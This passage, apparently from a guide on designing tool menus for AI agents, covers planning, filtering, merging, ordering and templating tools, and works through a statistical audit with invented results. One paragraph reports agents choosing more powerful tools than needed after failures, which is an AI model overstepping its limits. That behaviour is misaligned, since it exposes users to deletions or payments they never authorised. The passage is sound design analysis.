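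Planning first reduced how often Qwen3.5-122B carried on, from 58% of tasks when it worked alone to 3 to 4% when it wrote the plan and a second model executed it. Cheng and colleagues think that listing the required capabilities before acting exposes the missing ones. A developer could use the same step to trigger another search, or to show the full list of actions when the search finds nothing. The filter should never hide the action for reporting a problem, because an agent is most likely to need it when something else is missing.

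Hiding a tool can also improve safety. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many agents chose more powerful tools than they needed, especially after other tools had failed. GPT-5.2 did so 5 times at first and 35 times after repeated failures. It therefore makes sense to hide a tool that deletes files or sends money until a task clearly requires it, even if the agent sometimes has to ask for it.

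### Duplicates, order, wording and ties

**Merging duplicates** removes the clones that can shift the odds between other options. To find them, *UniToolCall* (2026) converts each tool's name and description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two tools as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.9. A high score should only mark a pair for review, since tools with opposite effects, such as pausing and resuming a subscription, may have almost the same description. Merging can also require writing new tools. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulations, cut its tools from 18 to 15. Some of the near-duplicates had features that their partners lacked, so it wrote combined tools and had another agent check them before it deleted the originals.

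The evidence that merging improves an agent's choices is indirect. *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging and filtering together raised accuracy in choosing tools by 8 to 39%, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of merging from that of filtering. OpenAI also recommends combining functions that an agent always calls in sequence, which removes a choice.

**Rotating the order** of the tools gives each one a turn in first place, an advantage that often decides between near-identical tools. This makes the split fairer over many calls, but position can still decide each individual call. Rotation may also raise costs, because providers can process a prompt more cheaply if it begins the same way as a recent one. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, changing a tool definition can prevent this saving. Reordering the list probably does too. Changing the order only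 between conversations would limit the extra cost.

**Writing every description to one template** reduces the influence of praise and unusual wording. A template might have fields for what the tool does, what each input means, and its limits, price and side effects. In Wang's experiment, putting limits in separate fields helped one of the two models resist praise. The developer has to rewrite descriptions whenever providers change their tools, and descriptions that follow the template can still contain false claims. With tool search, the wording also affects whether the agent finds a tool. Anthropic advises using keywords that match how users describe their tasks, so a template that is too terse could hide a good tool. A provider could also add keywords to appear in more searches.

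**Phrasing defaults permissively** reduced their effect in both collective-action games. A developer could write "30 days is shown by default; select whatever period suits the task". This wording also weakens good defaults, so it makes most sense when the developer has no reason to think the default suits most users. If the developer does have a reason, it is better to state it, so that an agent can check it against the request. Nobody seems to have tested these wordings on tool settings.

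**Choosing at random among equivalent tools** takes the decision away from the model, as Blankenstein and colleagues did to reduce GPT-4.1 mini's bias. The tools must be equivalent for the particular user, including in price, speed and what they do with the data. Random choice makes faults harder to reproduce, so the program should record which tool it picked. If that tool stores information between calls, the program should keep using it for the rest of the task. If the program decides which tools are suitable by comparing scores with a threshold, separate yes/no questions give steadier scores, though they made Jev's choices less accurate.

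### A worked audit

Suppose a travel company's agent has two flight-search tools, A and B, and still lists an old version of A. The developer wants to know whether the old version acts as a decoy. An audit could go as follows:

1. Build two menus that differ only in the old tool. The long menu has all three tools in one of their six orders. Deleting the old one gives the short menu, so A and B keep their wording and their relative order.
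2. Collect 390 different real requests that both A and B can handle, and give each of the six orders to 65 of them.
3. Run every request twice with the short menu and once with the long one, keeping the model version and settings fixed. Mix the runs together, so that an unannounced model update cannot look like a menu effect.
4. For each request, compare the tool that the agent called in the three runs.

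The number of requests comes from a standard formula for comparing two shares:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after the change. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 independent trials per menu. The audit uses 390 because that number divides evenly among the six orders. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 trials per menu.

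The table shows invented results. In the first run with the short menu, the agent called A for 195 of the 390 requests.

| Compared with the first short-menu run | Switched to A | Switched away from A | Change in A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second run with the short menu | 17 | 14 | +1 point |
| Run with the long menu | 55 | 16 | +10 points |

The first row shows how much the agent's choices vary by chance. The change in the second row is much larger and mostly in one direction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. Adding the old version raised A's share from 50% to 60%, which violates regularity, so the developer has good reason to delete the old version. The developer should also look at each order separately, but 65 requests per order are only enough to reveal large differences between orders.

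The formula assumes independent trials, so the unit of analysis must be the request and not the call. Sending 39 requests ten times each also gives 390 calls, but if the agent nearly always answers a given request the same way, they contain little more information than 39 calls. The number of trials that they are worth is roughly:

effective trials = calls / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of calls per request, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 390 calls provide only as much information as 71 independent trials. Answers to requests generated from one template can also be correlated. Using the same requests for both menus usually makes the comparison more precise. If the answer differs between menus for only 20% of requests, about 150 requests are enough to detect a 10-point change.

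A developer who tests five harmless changes at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so some requests are worth holding back for a single check of the changes that looked important.

Calling A more often may not help users, so the developer should also compare how many tasks the agent completes. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) did this for software-fixing agents by removing tools from their list. Removing a chat tool and a project-planning tool together made no significant difference, but removing the log-reading tool as well clearly lowered accuracy. However, each model had only 25 runs with each set of tools. If an agent succeeds about half the time, that is enough to reliably detect only a change of at least about 40 percentage points, so removing the chat and planning tools could still have had a large effect.
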